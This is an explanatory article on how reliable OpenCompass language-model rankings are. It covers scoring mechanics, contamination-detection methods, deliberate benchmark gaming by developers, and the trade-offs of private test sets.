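# How far OpenCompass scores can be trusted: contamination, gaming and reproducibility

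## What an OpenCompass score is

OpenCompass is a platform for testing large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, develops it and publishes rankings of models from companies around the world. The rankings are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with scoring rules, so that different models take the same test. Developers and journalists cite the scores as evidence of how good a model is, and above all of how close Chinese models have come to American ones. The laboratory also trains its own models, including Intern-S2 and Atria Dawn Preview, which 赵 (2026) reported on in September 2026 in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区*.

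The platform dates from July 2023. According to OpenCompass's change log, the team added models to the ranking week by week in the first months, including GPT-4 in early August, Alibaba's Qwen-7B a few days later, and the laboratory's own InternLM-20B in September. On 30 January 2024 the laboratory released version 2.0, which added private test sets to the public ones. The team also gave the parts new names that OpenCompass still uses: CompassKit for the testing tools, CompassHub for a catalogue of benchmarks, and CompassRank for the website with the rankings.

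Liu (2024), in *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning*, reported the first OpenCompass 2.0 results for the news service Yicai. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo came first with 61.8 points out of 100, and three Chinese models (Zhipu's GLM-4, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0) scored slightly lower. Chen Kai, a scientist at the laboratory, warned that the small gap did not mean the models were equally capable. The total combined scores for several skills, and the Chinese models were close to GPT-4 Turbo in knowledge and language but far behind in reasoning.

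### Software, public ranking, private ranking

People use the name "OpenCompass" for three different things, and a criticism of one often leaves the others untouched.

The OpenCompass software is free, and anyone can install it with a single command. It covers more than 100 benchmarks, and the team is still extending it. In September 2026 OpenCompass released AgentCompass, a companion tool for testing agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with the help of other programs. Whoever runs the software chooses the model, the benchmarks, the wording of the prompts and the method of marking. So when a developer reports a score "on OpenCompass", it may have produced that score on its own machines, without the OpenCompass team in Shanghai being involved. Developers have used the software this way since soon after the platform launched. The Chinese developers TigerBot and Baichuan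 had both adopted it to evaluate their own models by early September 2023.

CompassAcademic is a ranking that the OpenCompass team compiles from public benchmarks. According to OpenCompass' *Guide to Reproducing CompassAcademic Leaderboard Results*, the team updates the ranking about every two weeks, removes models once they are six months to a year old, and retires benchmarks on which scores have almost stopped rising. It also publishes the configuration file behind the current ranking, so outsiders can in principle rerun it.

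CompassBench is a test set that the team writes and whose real questions it keeps private. Since July 2024 the team has published the marking rules and some sample questions, but according to OpenCompass' *CompassBench 介绍* ("Introduction to CompassBench") the real maths and agent questions differ from the samples. The January 2026 edition covered 26 models. The team announced it under the platform's Chinese name, Sinan, in 司南's *Gemini-3-Pro-Preview登顶,大模型迈入Agent元年* (2026). A model's total in that edition is a weighted sum of six abilities: maths and tool use count for a quarter each, and language, reasoning, knowledge and code for an eighth each. CompassAcademic also has six parts at present, but they are public benchmarks with equal weights, so a model's total in one ranking is a poor guide to its total in the other.

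### From a question to a verdict

One sample question in the January announcement is to find the probability that a hand of five cards drawn from an ordinary pack of 52 contains more suits than ranks. The answer is 223/8330, or about 2.7%.

*OpenCompass* (Cao, Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the team's account of its own platform, describes how the software processes such a question. The software first turns the question into a prompt, which can include worked examples before the question (a few-shot prompt) or give only the task (a zero-shot prompt). For CompassBench questions with a definite answer, the 2024 rules prescribe a zero-shot prompt that tells the model to reason step by step and specifies the format of the final answer.

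The model then writes its reply. For CompassAcademic, the team suggests a maximum length of 32,000 or 64,000 tokens (word fragments) and a temperature of 0.6. That temperature leaves some randomness in the choice of words, so a model can get the card problem right on one run and wrong on the next. To reduce the effect of this randomness, the team ran all of CompassBench four times in January and averaged the results.

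OpenCompass usually scores base models, which are trained only to continue text and not to chat, in a different way. It can measure the perplexity of each answer option, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability, and count the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. CompassAcademic mainly tests chatbots, so its scores come from written replies.

Next, the software has to find the answer in the model's reply. It can remove the reasoning that some models print before their conclusion, then use pattern matching to find the final result, such as a letter for a multiple-choice question or a formula for a maths problem. Under the 2024 CompassBench rules, a reply counts as wrong if the software can't extract an answer from it, so the score also partly measures whether a model follows formatting instructions.

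The software then marks each reply right or wrong. On the card problem, one reply from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview ended with 223/8330, and one from Ring-1T, an open-source model, ended with 79/1190, about 6.6%, after counting some hands twice. A simple rule can grade both, since a formula parser only has to compare each fraction with the answer key. Rules do worse when a correct answer is in an unexpected form, such as a fraction spelled out in words. In those cases, the software can use a judge model, a second language model that decides whether the reply agrees with the key. As of early 2026, CompassAcademic used CompassVerifier-32B, a judge model that the OpenCompass team publishes.

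The software can also combine the two methods. In what Cao and colleagues call the cascaded mode, the rule marks every answer and the judge marks only those the rule rejects. In the parallel mode, both mark every answer, and an answer counts as correct if either accepts it. In both modes, adding the judge can raise a score but never lower it. This gives credit to right answers in odd formats, but an answer that either method wrongly accepts also counts as correct.

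Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no answer key, so the judge compares the model's reply with a reference reply, typically from a leading closed model. Under the 2024 CompassBench rules, the judge picks one of five grades, from "much better" to "much worse", using a checklist for each question as a guide. The score is a win rate against one opponent, so it would change if the team chose a different opponent.

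### How six scores become one

The software averages the verdicts on each benchmark's answers, and CompassAcademic's headline number is the plain mean of six benchmark scores. Cao and colleagues reprint the ranking, with Gemini-3-Pro-Preview first and GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, second. The last column below shows how much each benchmark adds to Gemini's lead, calculated by dividing the difference between the two models' scores on that benchmark by six.

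| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | GLM-5 | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 92.79 | 93.16 | −0.06 |
| HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) | Expert questions in dozens of subjects | 37.98 | 28.13 | +1.64 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 91.54 | 85.35 | +1.03 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 93.44 | 95.83 | −0.40 |
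| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across academic fields | 89.31 | 85.23 | +0.68 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competition programming | 82.86 | 86.19 | −0.56 |
| Average | | 81.32 | 78.98 | +2.34 |

Gemini's six scores add up to 487.92, for an average of 81.32. GLM-5, which the team tested in a version compressed to 8-bit numbers, averages 78.98. HLE accounts for 1.64 points of Gemini's 2.34-point lead. (The shares in the last column miss the total by a hundredth because of rounding.) GLM-5 is ahead on three of the six benchmarks, and without HLE, Gemini would lead by only 0.84 points.

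Although the benchmarks are weighted equally, one on which all the strong models score alike barely affects their order. The top five models all score between 91.68 and 94.64 on IFEval, so it does little to separate them. HLE separates Gemini from the rest but hardly distinguishes the next four models, which all score between 28.13 and 28.64.

Each question counts for more in a benchmark with fewer questions. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and HLE has 2,500, of which OpenCompass uses those without images, but each benchmark makes up one sixth of the average. A model that goes from always failing one AIME problem to always solving it gains 3.33 points on AIME and 0.56 on the average, while one HLE question adds roughly a hundredth of a point to the average. GLM-5 leads third-placed GPT-5 by 0.14 points, so a single AIME problem could reverse their order. Gemini's AIME score of 93.44 matches 897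 correct answers out of 960, the number of answers that 32 passes through the 30 problems would produce. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck but don't make up for the small number of problems.

The table is undated. It appears in the 8 June 2026 version of the paper and includes GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5, successors to models that the team tested for the January edition of CompassBench, so it dates from between late January and early June. By September, 赵 reported, the Chinese developer Nex-AGI was comparing its models with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which is in the table. The table still illustrates the arithmetic well, but it is a poor guide to which models lead at the end of 2026.

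Comparing averages from different dates is even riskier, because the team changes the benchmarks. An earlier version of OpenCompass' *CompassAcademic Leaderboard* used eight benchmarks, including BBH (reasoning puzzles), MATH-500 (competition maths) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averages 78.96 across those eight in the full table OpenCompass published in that period, which includes models up to April 2025, but 52.64 in the 2026 table.

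GPT-4.1 had not become worse, since its scores on IFEval (88.17) and MMLU-Pro (81.02) are identical in both tables. The team had dropped BBH, MATH-500 and HumanEval, on which the model scored between 87 and 96, and added HLE, on which it scored 6.04. Its scores also fell from 50.00 to 35.31 on AIME and from 68.25 to 37.24 on LiveCodeBench, presumably because the newer editions contain harder or less familiar problems. An OpenCompass average therefore means very little without its date and list of benchmarks.

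### Contamination, gaming, reproducibility and opacity

Even with the date and the list, a score can mislead for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions, with or without their answers. It can happen by accident. For example, the AIME 2025 problems are on the public web, including in a dataset that OpenCompass offers for download, and a developer who collects web pages in bulk may pick them up without noticing. The model may then recall an answer it is supposed to work out. It is hard to say how well outsiders can detect contamination.

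Gaming is deliberate work to raise a model's ranking above what its general ability would earn. It doesn't require leaked questions. Suppose a developer notices that 30 AIME problems determine a sixth of the CompassAcademic average, pays for thousands of new problems in the same style, and trains a model heavily on them. A search of the training data for AIME questions would find nothing, but the model would still rise in the ranking because of one narrow skill.

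A score is reproducible if other people who run the same model with the same settings get the same result, apart from small random differences. A reproducible score may still be undeserved, because a model that has memorised an answer through contamination will tend to give it every time. An honest score can also be impossible to reproduce if nobody wrote down a setting.

A score is opaque when outsiders cannot inspect the questions, the replies or the marking behind it. The OpenCompass team keeps CompassBench partly opaque because developers cannot easily train on questions they have never seen. Outsiders therefore have to take the team's word that the questions are good and the answer key is correct. For CompassAcademic, the team has published the configuration file and some 4.4 million rows of model predictions. This helps outsiders check the ranking, but public questions are also the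 most likely to end up in training data.

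## Contamination: what the detection methods show

The surest way to find contamination is to search a model's training data for the test questions. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 and published the overlap. Most developers of open models release the model but not its training data, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs. OpenCompass' documentation page *Data Contamination Assessment* explains two ways to do this. Outside researchers devised both in 2023, and the worked examples use models from that year, so they are useful for judging the methods but provide little evidence about the models people use now.

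### Loss on old and new questions

*Skywork* (Wei, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a report on a Chinese-English model of the same name, describes one method. It uses GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. Developers may train on GSM8K's training split but should keep its test split out of the training data. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 write a further set of questions in the same style as a reference set, which they assume no model has seen.

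The tester runs the model over the text of the questions and answers in the training, test and reference sets and records the language-modelling loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts each token on average. If the model was trained on none of the sets, the three losses should be about equal. A test loss well below the reference loss suggests that the test split leaked into the training data. A training loss well below the test loss suggests only that the model has fitted the training split.

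These are OpenCompass's measurements for six models, with the two differences added:

| Model | Training split | Test split | Reference set | Test minus reference | Test minus training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aquila2-34B | 0.78 | 1.16 | 1.35 | −0.19 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.27 | −0.12 | 0.65 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.76 | 1.13 | 1.19 | −0.06 | 0.37 |
| Yi-6B | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
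| InternLM-20B | 1.41 | 1.52 | 1.47 | +0.05 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.78 | 1.33 | 1.20 | +0.13 | 0.55 |

Aquila2-34B, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, shows the clearest sign of test leakage. Its gap of 0.19 means the model gave a typical token of the test text a probability about 21% higher than a typical token of the reference text. The leak came from a maths dataset, recommended by a partner team, that contained all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The academy withdrew the model's GSM8K results after discovering this.

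Alibaba's Qwen-7B had evidently fitted the training split, where its loss is 0.55 lower than on the test split. But its test loss is above its reference loss, so there is no sign that it had seen the test questions. Qwen-14B's test loss is 0.12 below its reference loss, a gap closer to Aquila2's than to Yi-6B's, but the method has no threshold for deciding whether a gap of that size indicates contamination.

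The documentation wrongly labels all these values as perplexities. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and never falls below 1, but the table contains 0.50 and 0.78. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has also published the same three Qwen-7B values as losses. The true perplexities for Aquila2-34B would be about 3.2 on the test split and 3.9 on the reference set. The wrong label doesn't affect the comparison between models, but it would mislead anyone who compared these numbers with real perplexities from another source.

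A more serious problem is that the losses depend on who measures them. Wei and colleagues measured a gap of 0.51 between test and reference loss for Aquila2-34B, more than twice OpenCompass's figure. They also put Qwen-7B's test loss 0.03 below its reference loss, while OpenCompass put it 0.13 above. That difference of 0.16 is nearly as large as the gap that makes Aquila2 look contaminated in OpenCompass's run. The two teams may have formatted the text differently. Aquila2 stands out in both sets of measurements, so that finding looks solid, but a gap of 0.05 or 0.10 is weak evidence either way.

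Fitting the training split is legitimate, but it can raise a score a great deal. Wei and colleagues trained an early, weak version of their own model on a billion tokens of material close to the benchmarks. Its score rose from 6.9 to 40.7 on GSM8K and from 28.3 to 50.8 on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, but its loss on ordinary web text got worse in both English and Chinese.

### Questions that were already on the web

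The other method in the documentation checks whether test questions appear on the web. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched Bing for each multiple-choice question together with its correct answer. They then checked whether the matching pages were in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers train on. They allowed for small changes in wording. They labelled each question as clean, on the web without its answer, or on the web with its answer.

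OpenCompass's software uses these labels to report a model's accuracy on each group. If the accuracies are close, contamination has had little effect. If the model does much better on exposed questions, the documentation describes the model as heavily contaminated.

Li and colleagues searched the web for questions from six benchmarks and found the highest share, 45.8%, for C-Eval. Of its 1,346 questions, 547 were online with their answers and 69 without. The share was 29.1% for MMLU, a large English test of academic knowledge, and only 1.1% for Winogrande, whose creators wrote the questions from scratch.

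OpenCompass gives C-Eval results for two models, grouped by whether the questions and answers were online. Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, scored 67.32% on clean questions, 71.01% where only the question was online, and 81.17% where the answer was online too, which is the order one would expect from contamination. Qwen-7B scored 58.97%, 49.28% and 67.82% on the same groups, so it did worst where only the question was online. But that group has only 69 questions, and Qwen-7B would have roughly matched its accuracy on clean questions by answering 41 correctly instead of 34. A difference of seven questions is too small to support any theory about why seeing a question without its answer would lower a score.

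The gap of nearly 14 points for Yi-6B is based on hundreds of questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It could still arise without memorisation if the questions that many websites copy are easier than the rest, for instance because they are standard textbook exercises.

Li and colleagues also tested two models trained mainly on English, which should have done better on the exposed questions too if those questions were simply easier. Llama-2 7B rose only from 31.4% on clean questions to 33.6% on questions with exposed answers, and Mistral 7B fell from 47.2% to 46.1%. In the same tests, Yi-6B gained 14 points, Qwen-7B nearly 7 and Baichuan2-7B nearly 4. This counts against the idea that the exposed questions were easier but doesn't rule it out. Llama-2 was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and a question that is hard for other models can be easy for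 a model trained on Chinese textbooks.

Yi-6B's accuracy in science and engineering was 53.70% on clean questions and 85.61% on those with exposed answers, while in social science it was 81.60% and 83.09%. The gap may be larger in science and engineering because a memorised answer helps most where the model would otherwise have to do a calculation that it often gets wrong. Alternatively, the exposed science questions may be the ones that need no calculation. Separating the two explanations would require comparing exposed and clean questions of equal difficulty.

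Exposure to test questions does not always raise scores. About a quarter of MMLU's questions were online with their answers, yet Yi-6B scored less than one point higher on those than on clean ones. A page in Common Crawl may not have been in a particular model's training data, since developers filter what they collect. The search also misses private data, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Aquila2's leak came through a dataset passed on by a partner, which a web search would be unlikely to find.

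### Three tests of InternLM2

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a stake in the rankings, so the evidence on its own InternLM2 models deserves a closer look. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 models, including InternLM2. The study was not fully independent of the laboratory, because its corresponding author, Pengfei Liu, is affiliated with it.

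Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase questions from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of competition problems. They then cut off each original and paraphrase at five random points and checked whether the model being tested predicted the next five tokens exactly. A model that has memorised the original wording should do much better on the original than on the paraphrase.

Qwen-7B predicted 38.47% of these five-token sequences in GSM8K's original training questions but only 21.52% in the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44.06%. The drop for the test questions was 8.52%. Xu and colleagues subtract the second drop from the first to cancel out the effect of the paraphrasing itself. Qwen-7B's difference was 35.54 points, the highest of any model. InternLM2-20B had 29.11, Aquila2-34B had 23.12 and Mistral-7B had 0.96.

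InternLM2-20B-Base, an earlier version from before the laboratory's additional training on science and other specific skills, had −2.42. The laboratory's own loss measurements show the same pattern. InternLM2-20B's test loss was 0.35 above its training loss, while the Base version's two losses were almost equal. The additional training therefore apparently included GSM8K's training split. InternLM2-20B showed no sign of test leakage, since its test loss was 0.04 above its reference loss.

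Xu and colleagues warn that their measure "does not imply cheating". OpenAI, for example, openly used the GSM8K and MATH training splits for GPT-4. The researchers complain that many developers don't document such use, which makes comparisons unfair.

The subtraction also fails, as they acknowledge, if both splits leaked, because the two drops cancel. In their results on MATH, Qwen-14B's accuracy dropped by 34.19% on paraphrased training questions and 31.04% on paraphrased test questions, a difference of 3.15. Llama-3-8B had almost the same difference, 3.07, but its drops were only 8.90% and 5.84%. Judged by the difference alone, the two models look equally uncontaminated, but the separate drops suggest that Qwen-14B had learned the wording of both splits unusually well.

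In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) count a model as contaminated if it scores higher on a benchmark than its performance on similar questions would predict, whatever the cause. They had GPT-4 Turbo write new questions in the style of each benchmark and tested a set of reference models on both the old and the new questions. They then fitted a curve that predicts a model's benchmark score from its score on the new questions, which corrects for differences in difficulty. In their illustration, a model that gets 60% on the new questions should get 37% on the benchmark. It gets 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

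In a validation test on 61 deliberately contaminated models, the method detected 98.4% of them. It found no significant score inflation in four InternLM2 models with 1.8 or 7 billion parameters, relative to new questions of the same kind. The 20B model was not tested.

Dekoninck and colleagues did find a large gap when they used an existing benchmark, MathQA, for the comparison. InternLM2-7B scored 62.09% on GSM8K, about 19 points more than expected from its MathQA result. They suspect that much of the gap comes from the difference in format. MathQA is multiple-choice and their set-up required an immediate answer, while GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, which small models trained for step-by-step maths depend on.

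These results are compatible. InternLM2 had probably trained on GSM8K's training questions, so their wording was familiar. What it learned also worked on new questions of the same type, so its GSM8K score was not inflated relative to its performance on those. It worked less well on a maths test with a different format. If the 20B model resembled the smaller ones in this respect, its GSM8K score was a fair measure of its skill at GSM8K-style problems but a weaker guide to its general maths ability.

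The methods can also disagree in the other direction. Mistral-7B showed almost no sign of leakage in Xu and colleagues' test, yet Dekoninck and colleagues estimated that its GSM8K score was 8.25 points too high. One possible reason is that a model can learn reworded versions of test questions. When Dekoninck and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model on rephrased GSM8K test questions, its score was inflated by about 50 points. Comparing its scores on the original and rephrased questions showed no inflation, while a comparison with new questions put the inflation at 56 points. However, their method measures inflation relative to other models, so it would miss contamination that all of them share.

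### Checking the current ranking

The two contamination checks built into OpenCompass are of little use for the rankings people cite today. The loss comparison supports only GSM8K, and it requires the probability the model assigns to each token of a text, which outsiders generally cannot get for closed models such as Gemini. The web-search labels cover C-Eval, MMLU, and two older English tests, HellaSwag and ARC. None of these five benchmarks is among the six in the 2026 CompassAcademic table, so the checks provide no direct evidence about whether contamination affects its headline average.

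Li and colleagues published their software, so others can extend the web search to newer multiple-choice tests. But the labels go out of date quickly. The exposed share of some academic benchmarks grew by as much as 21 percentage points between 2020 and 2023, so a question that was clean in 2023 may have been widely available online by the time a 2026 model was being trained.

*Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* describes another method for multiple-choice tests, shuffling the contents of the answer options. Shuffling leaves the meaning unchanged, so a model that responds differently to the published order than to other orders has probably seen it before. Of the six current benchmarks, this method would suit MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. It has no obvious use for AIME, where the answer is a number, or for LiveCodeBench, where it is a program.

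### Fresh questions

The alternative to detecting contamination is to use questions that are newer than the model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such questions. One of its clean comparison sets was LiveMathBench, a maths benchmark from the OpenCompass team, published in dated editions. Three of the paper's authors work at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

A test for contamination is to give a model the first part of a problem and check whether it can reproduce the rest word for word. One problem in MATH-500, a selection from MATH that CompassAcademic used until it changed its benchmarks, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly (whether 2^24 is a perfect nth power) and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B made up a different question.

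The table shows how often two models reproduced the remaining 40% of a problem exactly after reading the first 60%.

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, although an essential part of the question was often missing, compared with 2% on LiveMathBench. A difference in difficulty could explain why a model solves fewer problems on a new test, but not why it can reproduce the half of an old problem it wasn't shown. Llama's low figures make it unlikely that the endings were easy to guess. These results are much stronger evidence of contamination than a small gap in loss, and MATH-500 counted towards OpenCompass's public ranking.

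Contamination of this kind can mislead researchers as well as readers of rankings. Other teams had reported that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, improved Qwen2.5 models at maths even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the improvement on MATH-500 and found that part of it came from the model getting used to the chat format. They then repeated the training on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards still helped, but random rewards brought no reliable gain. They concluded that random rewards had mostly helped the model retrieve what it had already memorised.

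A fresh set of questions rarely matches the old one in difficulty, so a lower score on it is ambiguous. GPT-4.1's lower score on the newer edition of LiveCodeBench could reflect harder problems, contamination of the older edition, or both. A correction like the one in *ConStat* would help to tell these apart, but only if enough other models were tested on both editions. New sets also tend to be small. With 100 questions, a score of about 50% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way.

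Most importantly, new questions can end up in the training data of later models. AIME 2025 was clean for Qwen2.5-Math-7B because Alibaba released the model in 2024, before the competition. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview and GLM-5, the top two models in the 2026 CompassAcademic table, came out after the problems and solutions were online.

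## Gaming, and the private questions meant to prevent it

Developers prepare their models for benchmarks on purpose, as well as picking up test questions by accident, and it isn't always obvious when this preparation becomes unfair.

### When practice becomes gaming

Li Yan, a doctoral student at the Beijing Institute of Technology, describes two kinds of gaming in *大模型榜单，能不能信？* ("Can Rankings of Large Models Be Trusted?"), a June 2026 article by the business outlet AIX Caijing, published by 钛媒体. In the first, the developer trains the model on the test questions, or on copies with a few numbers or details changed, which Li compares to memorising the exam. In the second, the developer works out which skills the questions test, generates new questions that test them and trains the model on those, like a student working through mock exams.

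Knowingly training on the test questions is clearly gaming. A benchmark is a small sample of the problems people care about, and a score on it is useful only if the model would do about as well on the rest. Training on the questions with the names and numbers changed is hardly better, as Dekoninck and colleagues' experiment with reworded GSM8K questions showed.

Synthetic practice questions are harder to judge, because a model that works through thousands of new maths problems may actually get better at maths. A reasonable test is how far the improvement carries over to other tasks, for example from competition problems to the calculations in an engineering project. If the model improves only on competition problems, its CompassAcademic average rises by more than its general ability does.

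Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, measured this effect for Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), which ranks models by having users question two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. They fine-tuned a model on a fixed amount of data and raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little.

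The amount of carry-over varies, so there is no sharp line between teaching and gaming. Outsiders can rarely measure the carry-over because they don't know what a developer trained on.

### How common it is

Basically all large companies put data resembling benchmark tests into their training sets, according to Zhai Guangtao, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who leads the OpenCompass team. In a July 2025 interview with 闻 (2025) for the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart, Zhai called this "almost an industry default" and said that models would not get high scores without it.

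Zhai is in a good position to know, but named no company and cited no OpenCompass result. "Data resembling the tests" could mean reworded test questions or ordinary maths exercises. 闻 likens the practice to giving students the exam answers in advance, which fits the first meaning much better. Zhai was also explaining why the team had built a private question bank, and so had a reason to stress the weaknesses of public tests. Chen Chu, who works in the industry, similarly told AIX Caijing that developers train their models with high benchmark scores as a goal. These statements make it likely that the practice is common, but they don't show how much of any particular score is due to it.

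There seems to be no published case of a developer manipulating an OpenCompass ranking, including the Open VLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that handle images as well as text. Developers do advertise their positions on rankings in general, but that is not manipulation. 钛媒体 mentions Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Max, which came second on Code Arena in May 2026, and StepFun's Step 3.7 Flash, which came first for output speed on Artificial Analysis in June.

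The lack of a known case of gaming is only weak evidence that developers behave well. The questions, settings and software behind CompassAcademic are public, so a developer can test dozens of versions of a model on its own machines and release the one with the highest average. The OpenCompass team then tests the released model again, which removes most of the advantage from a lucky run. But a version that suits those questions better than the others keeps that advantage, and nobody outside the company would know about the other versions.

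### Meta and Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of gaming is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 with 1,417 points, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to 钛媒体, Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave long replies full of emojis. That version fell to fifth when the Arena corrected for style, and the version developers could download ranked 32nd.

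The Arena's organisers let a few companies test private versions of their models and publish only the result they liked best. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions before the Llama 4 release, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

Choosing the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. Each Arena score depends on a limited number of votes, so it includes some luck, and the highest score usually belongs to a lucky version. If 27 equally good versions each have a score with a margin of error of 20 points, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

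To test this on the real Arena, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. They could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so it isn't known how much Meta gained from choosing among them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same ranking, but the downloadable Llama 4's poor result doesn't depend on their analysis.

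Reiter (2025), a computer scientist, wrote in a blog post that large companies were gaming the two rankings he respected most, Chatbot Arena and the programming benchmark SWE-bench. He pointed out that a high position brings in money, especially from investors. American and Chinese companies have much the same incentive.

Some evidence points more towards Chinese developers. The first ten models in Xu and colleagues' chart of leakage signs are all Chinese, including two versions of the Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM2. But the chart mostly reflects the use of training questions, which is legitimate, and it leaves out the leading closed American models, so it can't show which country's developers game benchmarks more.

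### What CompassBench keeps secret

The OpenCompass team's main defence against gaming is CompassBench. For the August 2024 edition, the team published the judge model's instructions and sample questions for seven abilities: language, reasoning, knowledge, maths, code, instruction following and agent tasks. The samples for agent tasks were two public benchmarks, T-Eval and CIBench. The team says the real questions differ from the samples for maths and agent tasks, but gives no such assurance for the other five abilities.

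The team also keeps changing the questions, and it updates the ranking every three months. According to 司南, the team added recent programming competition problems, difficult new reasoning questions, and questions from users of CompassArena, its own site for comparing models, for the January 2026 edition.

The rules for taking part would prevent what Meta did on Chatbot Arena. The team accepts only models that are open or available to customers through an API (a connection that lets other programs send questions to a model), not internal development versions. It buys access to commercial models openly and publishes the results by default.

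Private questions prevent a developer from training on the test or on reworded copies of it, as long as the questions don't leak. They do much less to prevent practice on synthetic problems. A developer can generate thousands of problems like the samples, and the published weights show that maths and tool use make up half of the total score. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) reviews economic models in which the examiner also hides the weights. A developer who doesn't know which skills count most has to spread its effort more widely. Hiding CompassBench's weights would have the same advantage, but would make the total score very hard to interpret.

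If models scored well on public questions mainly because developers had trained them on those questions, they should do badly on CompassBench. Three Chinese models in the top ten of OpenCompass's 2026 CompassAcademic table (Kimi-K2.5, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) were also in the top ten on CompassBench in January, which is mildly reassuring. However, the January edition had only 26 models, so reaching the top ten was not very hard, and practice on similar questions could have helped on both rankings.

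Zhai's team has also built a bank of more than 100,000 private questions. 闻 reported a plan to publish it gradually, for example 500 questions a quarter, so that researchers can check results while most of the bank stays secret. Publishing the whole bank at that rate would take more than 50 years, but researchers could estimate its error rate from a single instalment if the team chose the questions at random. If 5% of the answers in the bank were wrong, a random sample of 500 would typically give an estimate between 3% and 7%.

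On that schedule, the team would have published about 2,500 questions by the end of September 2026, but it is unclear whether the releases have begun. *OpenCompass*, the team's 2026 paper, mentions neither the bank nor any quarterly release. The paper is mainly about the software, so the omission doesn't prove that there were no releases.

### Questions that outsiders can't check

An obvious objection to private questions is that outsiders can't check them for wrong answers or bias. One of the two sample questions that 司南 published in January 2026 shows why they might want to. It comes from surveying, where engineers take more measurements than they need and then adjust them to make them consistent. The question describes 18 measurements, 9 of them necessary, and 9 parameters with 2 constraints between them. The model has to fill in four blanks, and the correct answers are 9, 9, 16 and 2.

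Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got all four right, using a formula it attributed to a standard Chinese textbook. Grok-4.1, from the American company xAI, gave 7 instead of 16. The answer key follows from the formula, since 9 surplus measurements plus 9 parameters minus 2 constraints makes 16. But the question's terminology, though in English, seems to come from Chinese textbooks, which could favour models trained on more of them. One question can't show that the whole set has this bias, but outsiders could check for a pattern if they had access to the others.

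Truong and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the examiner hides the questions and answers but publishes what the test is supposed to measure, how it works and the evidence that it measures what it should. They point to the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Outside specialists also review the test.

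The CompassBench team has partly answered the objection to private questions by publishing rules and samples. But the rules come with no evidence that a higher score predicts better performance in real use, and they don't provide for outside review. The team could meet much of the objection by letting independent reviewers read a random selection of the questions in confidence.

### Questions that companies can keep

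A private question is no longer fully private once the team has used it to test a closed model such as Gemini, because the developer receives the whole question on its servers and can store it. Truong and colleagues consider this risk much greater than in human exams, because candidates can remember only a little of what they read. Since the team ran CompassBench four times in January, a closed model's developer may have received every question four times. The repetition could even help the developer tell the test questions from its customers' ordinary ones.

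Some developers may have received some of the questions even earlier. When a CompassArena user types a question, the site sends it to the models being compared, so the user questions in the January edition had probably already passed through several companies' systems. Chatbot Arena has the same problem on a larger scale. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all Chatbot Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%.

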